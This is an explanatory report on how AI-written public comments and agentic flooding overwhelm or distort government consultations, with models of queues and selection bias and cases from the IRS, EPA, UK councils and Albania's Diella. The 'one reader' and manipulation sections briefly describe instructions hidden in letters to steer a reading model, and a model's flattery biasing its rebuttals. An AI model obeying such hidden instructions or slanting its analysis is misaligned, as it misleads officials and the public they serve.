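# How mass public input can overwhelm or distort policy decisions made with AI

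## What happens when the public writes to an AI that helps make policy

Many governments ask for the public's views before they adopt a policy. They publish a proposal and collect comments through a web form or an inbox. Civil servants used to read all the comments, but some public bodies now pass part of that work to large language models, which are AI models trained on text to read and write ordinary language. An AI decision system is a large language model that sorts, summarises, weighs or decides on public input, together with the procedure around it.

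### Four roles for a model

When a model sorts messages, it labels each one by topic, by whether it is for or against, and by whether it duplicates another. When it summarises, it turns thousands of messages into a few pages, which officials read instead of the originals. When it recommends, it proposes what the government should do, and a person accepts or refuses. When it decides, its output takes effect without anyone's approval.

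Governments use AI in the first two roles today. The UK's Consult tool groups consultation responses by theme, and several US agencies use comment-analysis software. The practice extends beyond consultations. Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* mentions reports that the Trump administration used AI to evaluate federal workers' replies to its "Fork in the Road" email, which offered them a way to resign.

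AI's role in recommending policy is less clear. In the summer of 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body, announced an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" and claimed that it could help remove half of all federal regulations. Christopher Sweet, a DOGE associate, built SweetREX, a deregulation tool pitched to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). It is unclear whether HUD ever deployed it, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen, which opposes such uses. DOGE proposed to give a human reviewer 12 minutes for each AI-generated proposal. A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that an agency working this way has abandoned its legal duty to deliberate. So short a review also leaves little difference between the third role and the fourth, because a reviewer with 12 minutes can catch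 a blunder but can't redo the analysis, and in most cases the recommendation will stand.

### Diella, Albania's "AI minister"

Diella is the usual example of a model that decides. Albania's National Agency for the Information Society built it with Microsoft and OpenAI technology and launched it in January 2025 as a chatbot for e-Albania, the state's online services portal. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his cabinet whose job was to keep corruption out of public tenders. According to AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, the decree behind this made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running Diella.

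Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament challenged the arrangement. The Constitutional Court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. The court found that Diella is a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, and that the decrees did not appoint it to the Council of Ministers. The official or body given the power by law remains responsible for anything done through such a system. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the court also wants institutions to be able to suspend an AI system if someone may be manipulating its data, which matters when that data includes public input.

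The court did not rule on the merits, because it held that it could not review decrees of this kind and that the members lacked standing. Two judges dissented. *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) summarises their view that a minister must be a natural person who carries political and legal responsibility, and that calling Diella a minister is more than a matter of image.

In practice, Diella still helps citizens use government services. According to a video message in the avatar's voice, reported in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, version 4.0 handles about 20,000 interactions a day, in which citizens describe what they need in ordinary language and the system opens the right service and helps prepare the document. The message describes procurement as a future task. Rama has said that Diella will eventually help monitor state purchases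 and evaluate tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Economy minister Delina Ibrahimaj has set a target of using AI in public procurement by the autumn of the following year, apparently 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*.

Albania has not let an AI make a binding policy decision, and no other government appears to have done so. Even the job Albania plans to give an AI concerns companies' bids, not citizens' opinions.

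### The path of a message

Between a citizen's keyboard and a government's decision a message passes through six steps.

1. **Writing.** Someone composes the message, alone, from a campaign's template or with a chatbot. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* sees a benefit in the chatbot: influential comments tend to follow a professional format that most people have never learned, and a model can supply it. That might offset an old worry about consultations, that well-organised interests drown out diffuse ones.
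2. **Submission.** The sender files it through a form, an email address or the post.
3. **Identity check.** The agency establishes whether the sender is a real person who has written only once. Many procedures ask for a name and verify nothing, and some accept anonymous messages.
4. **Reading.** Officials or a model work out what the message claims and what it asks for.
5. **Aggregation.** An aggregation rule turns the many opinions into one collective result. It can be a formal count or just an official's sense of which themes came up most.
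6. **Decision and reply.** The government decides and, where the law requires it, explains itself to those who wrote.

Sorting and summarising happen in the fourth and fifth steps, and recommending and deciding in the sixth. Errors in one step carry into later steps. If the identity check misses that one person sent 500 letters under 500 names, even an accurate reader will report 500 supporters.

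### Notice and comment

The standard example of the whole path from public input to policy is notice and comment, the US procedure for making federal regulations, which Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act requires many agencies to follow. In *Ticking the Boxes*, Aida divides it into three duties: the agency gives notice of the proposed rule, takes public comments, and publishes the final rule with a response to every significant comment. A comment is significant, roughly, if it raises a point material enough to affect what the rule should say.

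The procedure has force because agencies must respond to comments. Another post on Notice & Comment draws on the legal scholar Donald Kochan, who concludes from appeals court cases that responses must "be coherent and substantive". A judge can then see which issues the public raised and why the agency reacted as it did. Agencies know a judge may look, so they have a reason to address awkward issues.

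Under this duty, the number of letters matters less than the number of points that need an answer. Ten thousand copies of one letter may contain only one such point, while a single letter from a trade association may contain twenty. A person or a computer program still has to go through all ten thousand copies to find out.

Aida's main argument starts from the fact that Congress wrote section 553 for human readers. People who have to answer an objection in writing sometimes discover that it is right, and they may not if a model drafts the answer. Sceptics reply that officials rarely make such discoveries anyway, because they have already spent months on the proposal when comments arrive. Aida grants some of this, though she finds the evidence unclear. The "logical outgrowth" test suggests that agencies do sometimes change their proposals, since courts use it to decide whether a final rule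 has moved so far from the proposal that the public deserves a new round of comment.

She also points out that when complying with the procedure takes less work, the case for reforming it weakens. This should bother people who think the procedure is too burdensome, because all the paperwork could remain while models write the comments and other models answer them.

### What public input is for

Rozenshtein, Patja and colleagues (2023), in *Bridget Dooling and Mark Febrizio on Robotic Rulemaking*, say notice and comment should help agencies act on good information and with democratic legitimacy. Legitimacy covers two different things, so counting three purposes is more useful than counting two.

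*Information* means facts and arguments the government lacks. An engineer who spots an error in a safety calculation supplies it, even if nobody agrees with her. *A measure of preferences* means how many people want what, and how badly. For this, the number of people who hold each view matters, and so does who wrote in and who stayed silent. *Consent* means that people, including those who lose, are willing to accept the outcome because they had a fair hearing.

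A process can do well at one of gathering information, measuring preferences and winning consent, and badly at another. Notice and comment is mainly meant to gather information, and section 553 does not require an agency to side with the majority of commenters. A good opinion poll measures preferences well but will almost never turn up the engineer's error. A process can also win consent without doing either well. Aida describes a hypothetical case in which HUD uses AI to draft the notice of a rule change, analyse the comments and write the responses, with an official checking each draft before publication. Commenters might be satisfied because they received fuller and more personal answers than ever, although nobody at the department had read even the best comments in full. Their acceptance would depend on a false belief about who had read their comments, and would probably end if they learned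 the truth.

How much a fault in public input matters depends on what the input is for. Duplicate letters do little harm when the aim is to gather information, but they make any count of how many people hold a view unreliable.

### One reader in place of many

Before language models, many officials shared the work of reading responses to a large consultation. They were short of time and disagreed about what mattered, so they read unevenly, but one official's blind spot affected only the letters that official read. When a single model reads every message, any weakness it has affects all of them in the same way.

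Suppose each reader tends to overstate or understate opposition to a proposal by some number of percentage points, and that these slants average zero across readers, with standard deviation *s*. If *k* readers with independent slants divide the letters equally, the slant of their combined tally has a standard deviation of *s*/√*k*. When *s* is 10 points, that is about 1.4 points for fifty officials, compared with 10 points for a single reader.

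Real officials are not independent, because they share a boss, training and often a view of the proposal. If the correlation between any two officials' slants is *ρ*, the figure becomes *s*√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*k*), and a correlation of 0.25 brings it back up to about 5 points for the fifty officials. The inputs are invented, but the formula is general. So the old arrangement gave real protection, but less than you would expect from the number of readers.

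Using one model in place of many officials makes the result easier to bias, both for outside campaigns and for managers inside the agency. A campaign can test wordings on a similar model until one works, then put that wording in every letter. With fifty officials, it would have to persuade each one separately, without being able to rehearse. Inside the agency, a manager can tell staff to rebut every critical comment, but a staff member may develop qualms while drafting. Aida argues that a model will not, and that its tendency to flatter the user may bias its response even to a neutral instruction. She somewhat overstates the difference, since developers do train models to refuse some requests. But "rebut these comments" looks like ordinary legal drafting and seems unlikely to trigger a refusal.

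Whoever runs the model has the same leverage. IntelliNews reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group. The accusations are unproven and concern the agency's own contracts, not anything the chatbot did, but they make it harder to argue that moving decisions into software takes them away from people who can be corrupted.

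On the other hand, one AI model is far easier to test than fifty officials. An agency can run the model on 1,000 comments that experts have already labelled and learn its error rate to within about 3 percentage points. Testing each of fifty officials as precisely would take 50,000 readings. If the test finds a bias in the model, the agency can apply a single correction to every message and rerun the entire consultation overnight, which would be impractical with fifty officials. Aida herself suggests benchmark tests and peer review of the code for models that help decide the substance of a rule.

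However, testing deals better with ordinary error than with attack. A set of labelled comments shows how the model treats ordinary writing, but an attacker looks for wording that nobody thought to test. Concentration is therefore a reasonable tradeoff where the agency tests its model and senders have little reason to game it, but a poor one where the stakes are high enough for someone to search for such wording.

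### Overload, misrepresentation and manipulation

A consultation that uses AI can go wrong in three ways, which call for different remedies.

*Overload* happens when an agency receives more messages, or more complicated ones, than it can read and answer properly in the time it has. It can happen even when every sender is real and sincere. The concern dates back to ChatGPT's release. Weeks later, in January 2023, the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Will ChatGPT Break Notice and Comment for Regulations?* (2023) argued that existing safeguards on submission kept the system from being overwhelmed. The worry is now called agentic flooding when it involves AI agents that file requests by themselves.

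*Misrepresentation* occurs when the agency reads everything correctly but still gets a false picture of what the public wants. It can be unintentional, as when only people who feel strongly write in, or deliberate, as when a sponsor invents supporters.

*Manipulation* means gaining influence that neither an argument nor the number of people behind it would justify. A sender can word a message so that the model misreads it or follows it as an instruction, or can exploit the rule that combines opinions. One message can be enough, so a small consultation is no safer than a large one.

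The three problems can make each other worse. An agency that can't keep up with its mail has good reason to have a model read it, and text written to fool a model can do harm only once a model reads it. Fixing one problem may also leave another in place. Strict identity checks would remove the invented supporters, but they wouldn't stop a real citizen, writing once under her own name, from hiding an instruction to the software in her letter.

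## How cheap writing exceeds the capacity to respond

### The sender's choice

Overload starts with people deciding, separately, whether a message is worth the trouble. Economists usually model the choice with a simple inequality. A person writes when

*p* × *B* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the message succeeds, *B* is what success would be worth to her, and *c* is what writing costs her in time, money and irritation. Plenty of people don't behave this way. Some never claim benefits due to them because the process humiliates them, and others write just to vent. But Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, point out that the model often describes a whole population well even when it gets individuals wrong.

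AI mainly lowers *c*. A chatbot can explain the rules, write the letter in the right legal style and spare the sender some of the frustration of dealing with an office repeatedly. Easier contact raised demand before AI, too. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%.

In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, describes asking an AI agent (a model that can use websites and other software by itself) whether the council tax band for his house was fair. It reported that his band was higher than all his neighbours' and suggested next steps. He stopped it there, but he reckons it would have researched, written and submitted an appeal for "one click and about 12p".

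A modest fall in the cost of writing can produce a large rise in letters. Suppose 100,000 people could comment on a proposal, and *pB* averages £5 among them with an exponential distribution, so that many care a little and a few care a lot. If a letter costs £20 in time and trouble, the share who write is e^(−20/5), or 1.8%, which is about 1,800 letters. If a chatbot halves the cost to £10, the share becomes e^(−10/5), or 13.5%, and about 13,500 letters arrive, more than seven times as many. These numbers are invented, and a different distribution would give a different multiple, but the effect is generally strongest where the old cost kept nearly everyone from writing.

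In this example, thousands of people who sincerely decide to write, without coordinating, can look like a campaign to the agency because the same few chatbots make writing easier for everyone at about the same time. Chatbots may also lead people to write who had never thought of doing so. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that offers, unprompted, to draft a complaint.

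Each writer ignores the delay her letter causes for everyone behind her in the queue. In a dispute, this can leave both sides worse off. mySociety, which runs the UK request site WhatDoTheyKnow, gives the example of planning, where one side's success is the other's failure, so both have a reason to send more. If each side doubles its output, neither gains an advantage and the planners have twice as much to read.

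### A queue near its limit

In a simple model of an office that can clear 1,000 messages a week, messages arrive at random and one official handles them one at a time. Handling times vary randomly, following an exponential distribution. The mean time from arrival to completion is then 1/(*μ* − *λ*) weeks, where *μ* is the number of messages the office can clear in a week (here 1,000) and *λ* is the number that arrive.

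At 900 arrivals a week, the wait is 1/(1,000 − 900) = 0.01 week, or 24 minutes of a 40-hour week. At 990 arrivals, it is 0.1 week, or four hours. So 10% more mail makes the wait ten times longer. Near its limit, the office has almost no idle time to catch up after a busy spell, so each busy spell runs into the next.

At 1,350 arrivals a week, there is no longer a stable average, and the backlog grows by 350 messages a week. A twelve-week surge leaves 4,200 messages waiting. If arrivals then fall back to 900, the office reduces the backlog by only 100 messages a week and needs another 42 weeks to clear it. An agency can therefore still be working through a surge long after the public has lost interest.

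Real offices have several officials, and comments tend to bunch up before a deadline, so the exact waits would differ. The backlog at 1,350 hardly depends on these details, because more mail comes in than goes out.

Longer messages have the same effect as more messages, because they reduce *μ*. If the average message takes 10% longer to handle, the office can clear only 909 a week. With 900 still arriving each week, the mean time rises from 0.01 to 0.11 week.

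A handful of slow messages can raise the average handling time. Prothero (2025), in *Schools Are Fielding Complaints Generated by AI. How You Can Tell*, reports one US school superintendent's estimate that complaints which might once have taken 15 minutes can now take three to four hours of staff time, not counting the lawyer's. That is 12 to 16 times as long. If 1 message in 100 took 12 times as long as the rest, the example office could clear about 900 a week, which would leave it no slack. At 2 in 100, it could clear about 820, and the backlog would grow by 80 a week.

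The superintendent's figure is one person's estimate and probably describes the bad cases. In a survey that Prothero reports, 6% of US educators were certain they had received an AI-written complaint, and another 10% suspected it. So these complaints are still fairly uncommon in US schools, but a small number is enough to use up an office's spare capacity.

### Eighty-four possible floods

Schmitz and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on whether this is happening. They use "agentic flooding" to mean any AI-driven surge in the volume or complexity of requests that substantially strains a service, even if people used only an ordinary chatbot with web search.

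They scanned the same 13 areas of government, from tax to public participation, in each of 12 countries. They used a language model with web search to identify 2,288 candidate services, then used further model calls to gather evidence and recommend whether to keep each one. Schmitz reviewed the recommendations. To enter the dataset, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier to submit, evidence that demand had changed, and a government source or reputable third party publicly attributing the change to AI. Only 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions passed. The requirement for public attribution eliminated the most candidates.

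Government officials attributed the surge to AI in 58 of the 84 cases (69%), and only outside sources did so in the other 26. Requests became more numerous in 50 cases (60%) and more complex in 76 (90%), and both happened in 42. In 87% of cases, people used a language model to write legally sophisticated text and then submitted it by hand. The researchers found no sign yet of AI agents working through government websites by themselves.

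Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, reported a 55% rise in caseload in 2025 and attributed it largely to AI-generated claims. Some of the letters they received ran to more than 4,000 pages.

Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't show that AI caused any of these surges. They collected only positive cases, so 84 out of 2,288 isn't a rate of flooding. Only 25 cases have figures over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release in 2022. The 90% figure for complexity may also be too high, because officials can recognise a chatbot's prose more easily than they can tell why they got more short forms than last year.

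But requiring a public attribution probably excluded many real cases. Schmitz told Local Government Lawyer that the true number of affected services is likely higher (*Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*).

Schmitz and colleagues argue that anyone who doubts AI's role would have to explain why so many separate bodies had made the same mistake independently. But such a mistake could have common causes, since officials in different countries read the same news about AI, and an overstretched agency anywhere has a reason to prefer an outside explanation for its backlog. The Australian government pointed to AI-generated freedom of information (FOI) requests while it was considering whether to bring back fees for making them. It might have been right about the requests, but it also had a reason to blame AI. The evidence that messages are getting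 longer seems more convincing than the evidence that there are more of them, because an official can see that a letter has 200 pages without having to explain why it was sent.

So far the strain looks moderate. Schmitz and colleagues found overworked staff and requests for bigger budgets, but they judge this modest compared with earlier surges such as mass comment campaigns, and they think services are unlikely to suffer an acute collapse. Local Government Lawyer's account opens with a warning that public authorities will soon run out of capacity, which goes well beyond the study.

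The worst cases were court claims and objections to tax valuations, where a successful request brings in money or forces the authority to do a lot of work, and where the difficulty of applying used to keep numbers down. A public consultation usually has the same open text box but pays the sender nothing, so people have less incentive to flood it unless they have a direct stake in the rule.

### How governments have responded

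Governments responded explicitly in 56% of the 84 cases, usually with narrow or non-binding measures such as guidance on using AI. Schmitz and colleagues divide the possible responses into suppressing demand and increasing capacity. Fees and in-person appointments suppress demand by raising the sender's *c*, while smaller payments and narrower eligibility do so by lowering *B*. Hiring staff, redesigning the service or processing requests with AI increases capacity by raising *μ*, the number of messages the office can clear.

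In 14 cases (17%) governments made it harder to submit. Japanese authorities, for example, blocked certain internet addresses from submitting to a consultation on national energy policy. In 13 cases (15%) governments redesigned the service, though only in small ways, such as by adding a tool for checking whether a case number is genuine. In 21 cases (25%) they introduced AI tools of their own, including one that analyses sentiment in comments on English local plans. Few of these AI tools handle more than one step of the process.

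Schmitz and colleagues expect suppression to become the default because it is the only response an agency can deploy once a surge has begun, while new identity systems and redesigned services take years. They recommend that governments check now which services are most exposed, add digital identity to them, and find out which responses would be legal. Fees and identity checks also reduce access, and a cap on the number of requests doesn't limit their length, so an agency could still receive a 4,000-page letter.

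### Tens of thousands of comments at the IRS

Two rules that the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), proposed in 2023 drew unusually many comments during notice and comment. *Tax Regulations* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists 44,821 comments on a rule about digital asset transactions and 29,989 on a rule about a tax credit for clean hydrogen. Of ten proposed tax rules that GAO picked at random, nine had 129 comments or fewer.

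Interest groups had given their members templates for the hydrogen comments. Some commenters on the digital assets rule reported that they had used AI, and others complained that AI-written submissions would bury their own. Software can match copies of a template, so officials can read one and count the rest. But an AI model writes a different letter for each person even when they are all making the same point, which makes duplicates harder to find. At three minutes each, 44,821 comments would take about 2,240 hours to read, or more than a year of one person's working time.

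IRS officials told GAO, however, that they had enough staff at the time and that the comments didn't substantially change the timetable for either rule. They used litigation-support software to find near-duplicates among the digital assets comments, but the IRS has used that software on only about five proposed rules. Officials sometimes find manual review quicker because uploading everything takes time.

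GAO still thinks the agency is underprepared. The IRS has no policy on mass or AI-written comments and no way to identify the AI-written ones. GAO recommended that it write a policy, but the Treasury disagreed, arguing that its existing guidelines reflect long experience and are deliberately flexible. GAO replied that the IRS manual contains no specific guidance on the subject. Results so far support the Treasury, since both rules came out. But that depended on having enough staff, and the queue example suggests that an agency can appear to be keeping up until shortly before it falls behind.

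### The surge in the UK

Media Drum World summarised complaints from councils and MPs' offices across the UK that the *Guardian* published in November 2026. Hollie Wickens, a caseworker for a Labour MP, said half the emails her office receives involve AI. Deborah Evans, who heads the professional body for council lawyers, said complaints to councils used to run to about two pages and most are now around ten times as long. The longest she knows of is 200 pages. Councils get no extra money when complaints rise.

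The published counts have grown much less than the page lengths. Transport for London received a record 4,769 FOI requests in 2025–26, but this was only 5% above the previous peak. Peters's *Drowning in AI tide* reports rises of 6% at Telford & Wrekin Council and 7% at Merton. MPs' offices may be worse off. The head of their staff's union branch says casework has at least doubled in every office that keeps its own figures.

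Telford & Wrekin's response rates fell when its requests rose by only 6%, as one would expect if the office was already close to its limit. This doesn't prove that AI, or even the extra requests, caused the fall.

Peters also reports a much larger case, in which an AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to a single planning application in Manchester.

The number of people who use AI doesn't show how many messages AI has added. Shakespeare Martineau's *AI-Generated Complaints* (2026) cites research by the Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales, that found signs of AI in 51% of a sample of complaint files. Many of those people would have complained anyway, because *pB* already exceeded the effort of complaining without AI, so their use of AI adds length but no extra complaints. Nobody seems to have measured how many of the 51% would otherwise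 have stayed silent, so the share of complaints caused by AI is unknown.

AI hasn't made writing easier for everyone equally, either. Wrigleys Solicitors' *How Can Academy Trusts Proactively Prepare For And Respond To The Use* (2026) reports from the same research that AI use was far higher among younger, better-educated and better-paid people. AI helps people who struggle to put a problem into words, as several of the officials who complain about the workload accept, but it currently also helps many people who were already good at complaining.

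UK authorities mostly can't refuse AI-written freedom of information requests. Under the Information Commissioner's Office guidance *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, a request that meets the legal requirements is valid whoever or whatever drafted it. An authority may consider refusing in some cases, such as when someone uses AI to repeatedly request much the same information. MPs have more freedom, and Graeme Downie's office has stopped answering automated "click to email your MP" campaigns to concentrate on individual constituents.

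### What is left when a model does the reading

An office can have a model read the messages it receives, but how much this helps depends on how much of the work is reading. If reading takes a fraction *f* of the time spent on each message, and a model does all of it instantly, the office can handle 1/(1 − *f*) times as many messages, a limit known in computer science as Amdahl's law. With *f* at 60%, the example office can handle 2,500 messages a week instead of 1,000, which is more than enough for the 1,350 that arrive. A faster model couldn't raise that limit, because officials would still have to check claims, reply and judge new arguments.

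As AI makes text easier to produce, checking it becomes harder. The ICO warns that AI-drafted requests may refer to decisions or case law that don't exist, and Evans has seen complaints that cite law from other countries. Software can catch much of this because it can easily look up whether a case exists. It is less help with a resident's account of what a social worker told her, because somebody has to go and ask.

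Replying is a bigger burden for complaints and FOI requests than for consultations. Notice and comment requires one answer per significant point, but 10,000 people who make valid FOI requests are each entitled to a reply. Replies also provoke further messages. If each reply brings another message with probability *r*, one original message leads to an average of 1/(1 − *r*) messages in total. If chatbots make it easier to answer back and *r* rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the average rises from 1.25 messages to 2, which is 60% more work with no new correspondents. Amardeep Gill, a lawyer who advises public bodies, told Peters that some complaints already go back and forth endlessly.

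People who work with councils disagree about whether AI should write the replies. Evans says this "doesn't necessarily work", and Shakespeare Martineau advises universities against answering automated complaints with automated decisions. Sarbjit Bakhshi of the London Office of Technology & Innovation is more optimistic and thinks costs needn't rise if councils use AI agents too. Each view may be right for a different kind of mail. A model can probably handle a question that has one correct answer and leave the sender satisfied. In a dispute, a long automated reply mostly gives the other side more points to contest using a chatbot.

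mySociety suggests publishing answers, so that one person's request saves others from having to ask. This lowers the number of requests without making it harder to send one. It works for information that many people want, but not for a complaint about one family's care.

Judging new arguments is the hardest part to speed up, and it matters most in policymaking. IRS officials told GAO that they must consider and address unique comments whether or not AI wrote them. Suppose a model reduces 44,821 comments to 200 distinct points. Someone who understands the tax code still has to decide whether each point means that the rule is wrong, which would take 100 working days at half a day per point. AI probably also increases the number of points, because a chatbot asked for objections to a rule will supply a dozen, some of which may be good.

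The number of points should still grow much more slowly than the number of comments, since people who ask similar chatbots about the same proposal will get similar objections. Notice and comment therefore seems better able to survive a surge than an FOI office, provided the agency can reliably tell a new point from a reworded old one. If the agency can't spare the 100 days, it may be tempted to use the model to judge the arguments too. The model's output would then determine which objections get an answer, even if the agency had only meant to use the model for summaries.

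## Why a large genuine response may not represent the public

Even if every message an agency receives comes from a real person who wrote only once, and the model reads them all correctly, the tally can badly misrepresent what the public wants. Most people didn't write, and their views may differ from those of the people who did. Statisticians call the resulting error selection bias.

### How 30% of the public sends 81% of the letters

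In a hypothetical town of 100,000 people, 30% oppose a plan and the rest support it. If 10% of opponents and 1% of supporters write to the council, it gets 3,000 letters against the plan and 700 in favour. This means 81% of the letters oppose a plan that 70% of residents support.

If opponents make up a share *q* of the public and are *r* times as likely to write as supporters, their share of the letters is *qr*/(*qr* + 1 − *q*). The council sees only that 81% of the letters oppose the plan. It would see the same figure if the town were evenly split and opponents were 4.3 times as likely to write, or if 81% of the town opposed the plan and both sides were equally likely to write.

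Some groups can be much keener to respond than others because they have more at stake. If a plan harms a few people a lot and benefits many people a little, *B* in the inequality *p* × *B* > *c* is much larger for the people it harms, so a larger share of them will think a letter is worth writing.

Officials sometimes quote comment tallies as if they measured public opinion. Balla, Beck and colleagues recount in *Lost in the Flood?* that Gina McCarthy, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, told the Senate in 2015 that the agency had received over a million comments on a water pollution rule and that 87.1% supported it. About 90% of the comments came from mass comment campaigns, in which organisations, mainly environmental groups, got many people to send the same or similar messages. An evenly divided public would have produced the same 87.1% if supporters were nearly seven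 times as likely to comment as opponents.

Making letters easier to write could make the mail more representative. Suppose *pB* averages £10 among opponents and £5 among supporters, with the exponential distribution used earlier. If the time and trouble of writing a letter are worth £20, the 30% who oppose the plan send 76% of the letters. If chatbots halve that burden for everyone, the opponents' share falls to 54%, because many lukewarm supporters also write. But if only the opponents use chatbots, their share rises to 90%. The effect of AI on selection bias therefore depends on who uses it, and the Legal Ombudsman's research suggests that uptake is uneven.

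### What 100,000 responses are worth

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the size of the error:

sample mean − population mean = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the share of the population that responds, *σ* is the standard deviation of opinion, and *ρ* is the correlation between responding and opinion. Both *σ* and *ρ* are calculated over the whole population, including people who didn't respond. For the correlation, responding counts as 1 and not responding as 0, while opposing the plan counts as 1 and supporting it as 0.

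The formula follows from simple algebra. The gap between the average among responders and the average in the population equals the covariance of responding and opinion, divided by *f*. The covariance is *ρ* times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no variable such as responding is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing by *f* gives *ρ* times the standard deviation of opinion times √((1 − *f*)/*f*). The result holds however the sample came about, provided people report their opinions truthfully.

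If 100,000 responses come from an evenly divided country of 50 million and the correlation is 0.005, then *f* is 0.002, √((1 − *f*)/*f*) is about 22.3 and *σ* is 0.5. The tally is off by 0.005 × 22.3 × 0.5, or 5.6 percentage points. A random sample has a typical error of *σ*/√*n*, which is that large when *n* is 80, so the 100,000 responses carry about as much information on the country's opinion as 80 people chosen at random. An official who mistook the responses for a random sample would report a margin of error of 0.3 points.

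Even a correlation as small as 0.005 means, in this case, that one side is 1.25 times as likely to write as the other. If 30% of the country opposed a plan and, like the town's opponents, were ten times as likely to write, the correlation would be about 0.05 and the responses would overstate opposition by 51 points. By average squared error, the usual measure of accuracy, the government would get a slightly better estimate by asking one person picked at random.

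A bigger response doesn't reduce the error if the imbalance stays the same. If one side is 1.25 times as likely to write, the error is 5.6 points whether 1,000 people respond or 100,000. The margin of error a careless analyst would quote shrinks from 3.1 points to 0.3, so the analyst becomes more confident in the same wrong answer. Meng calls this the big data paradox.

The correlation of 0.005 comes from Meng's analysis of a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, in which Trump voters were slightly less likely to report their preference. He estimates that with this correlation, reports from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as reports from 400 people chosen at random. He could calculate the correlation only because the election later showed the true result. The survey was designed to represent the whole electorate, whereas a consultation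 includes only people who choose to respond, so the imbalance in a consultation is probably larger.

### Evidence and arguments, not votes

US law avoids part of this problem by not treating comments as votes. *Preserving Democratic Legitimacy in the Application of A.I. to Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Corcoran, 2023) quotes a federal appeals court's test for which comments an agency must answer. A comment needs an answer if accepting its point would change the rule, or if the point casts doubt on whether the agency's position is reasonable. The number of people who made the point is not part of the test, so an agency may adopt a rule that most commenters disliked if it has good reasons.

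In reply to several campaigns, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau accepted that a rough count for and against may show how interested the public is, but said it had to base its decision on the facts and the law. *Policy Influence*, a study of lobbying in US rulemaking, quotes the reply. According to The Regulatory Review's *Mass Comments’ Opportunity Costs* (2021), 50,000 identical submissions are in most cases no different from one with the same content.

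The law professor Nina Mendelson thinks agencies dismiss commenters' preferences too readily. Congress often leaves agencies questions that depend on values as well as facts. For example, when the National Park Service proposed to allow jet skis on some of its waters, it could use evidence to assess noise and pollution, but deciding what a national park is for required a value judgment. Thousands of people wrote to oppose jet skis, and Mendelson found that the Park Service never engaged with their comments in the final rule.

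Her argument shows that the public's preferences can be relevant, but not that the number of comments is a good measure of them. An agency that fully accepted her view would still have to find out what people who didn't comment thought about jet skis.

### How US agencies respond to campaigns

Balla and colleagues tested whether the EPA gives weight to campaigns in practice. They studied the 22 White House-reviewed rules that the agency proposed in 2012 or later and completed by the end of the Obama administration, and that drew at least one campaign. These rules drew 1,049 campaigns in total. The median campaign had 285 letters, but a few very large ones raised the mean to 8,083. For comparison, they randomly selected up to 20 comments per rule from companies and other organisations, 417 in total.

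In its published responses, the EPA mentioned 81% of the campaigns and 79% of the organisations' comments at least once. But the average campaign got 3 mentions, while the average organisation's comment got 14.

The researchers then compared each proposed rule with the final version on five points, including how many businesses it covered, how strict its limits were and when it took effect. On average, the outcome matched what campaigns had asked for on 26% of the relevant points, and what organisations had asked for on 42%. The number of letters in a campaign made no detectable difference to mentions or matches, with a correlation of 0.01 for each.

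The gap between 26% and 42% is weaker evidence than it looks because the comparison is partly between industry and environmentalists. Businesses facing regulation wrote 81% of the organisations' comments, and groups that wanted stricter rules ran 68% of the campaigns. When Balla and colleagues controlled for sponsor type and comment length, the gap was no longer statistically significant. They don't claim to show what caused the EPA's choices.

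*Policy Influence* argues that it makes little sense to compare how often the EPA cites technical comments and form letters, because both can serve the same lobbying effort. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, has lawyers who write long technical comments and a digital team that organises form-letter campaigns. The study instead groups organisations into coalitions and examines whether each coalition got the policy it wanted. It finds little evidence that campaigns directly make success more likely. Coalitions did better when more members of Congress backed them, and members were more likely to get involved when a campaign was under way. However, legislators sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions, which run few of the campaigns.

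The finding that campaign size doesn't matter could still be misleading. If groups campaign hardest on the rules they expect to lose, their large campaigns will often fail even if each one helps a little. In 2014 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to let internet providers sell faster access, then changed course after a huge campaign against it. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, the FCC stated in the final rule only that the views of nearly 4 million commenters had informed the rule, without answering specific comments. A campaign that influenced a rule in this way would barely show up in a count of mentions.

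More recent studies use AI to trace individual requirements from the proposal to the final rule. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) matched 70,075 comments to requirements in EPA rules. The EPA revised 69% of the requirements that five or more commenters had addressed, and 51.5% of the others. But within any one rule the link was too weak to distinguish from chance, so contentious rules may attract both more comments and more changes. Which side commenters took also made little difference. The agency revised 62% of the requirements that had at least one opponent and 68% of those with at least one supporter, a gap that could easily be chance. If officials were counting votes, one would expect them to revise opposed requirements more often, though some requirements had both supporters and opponents.

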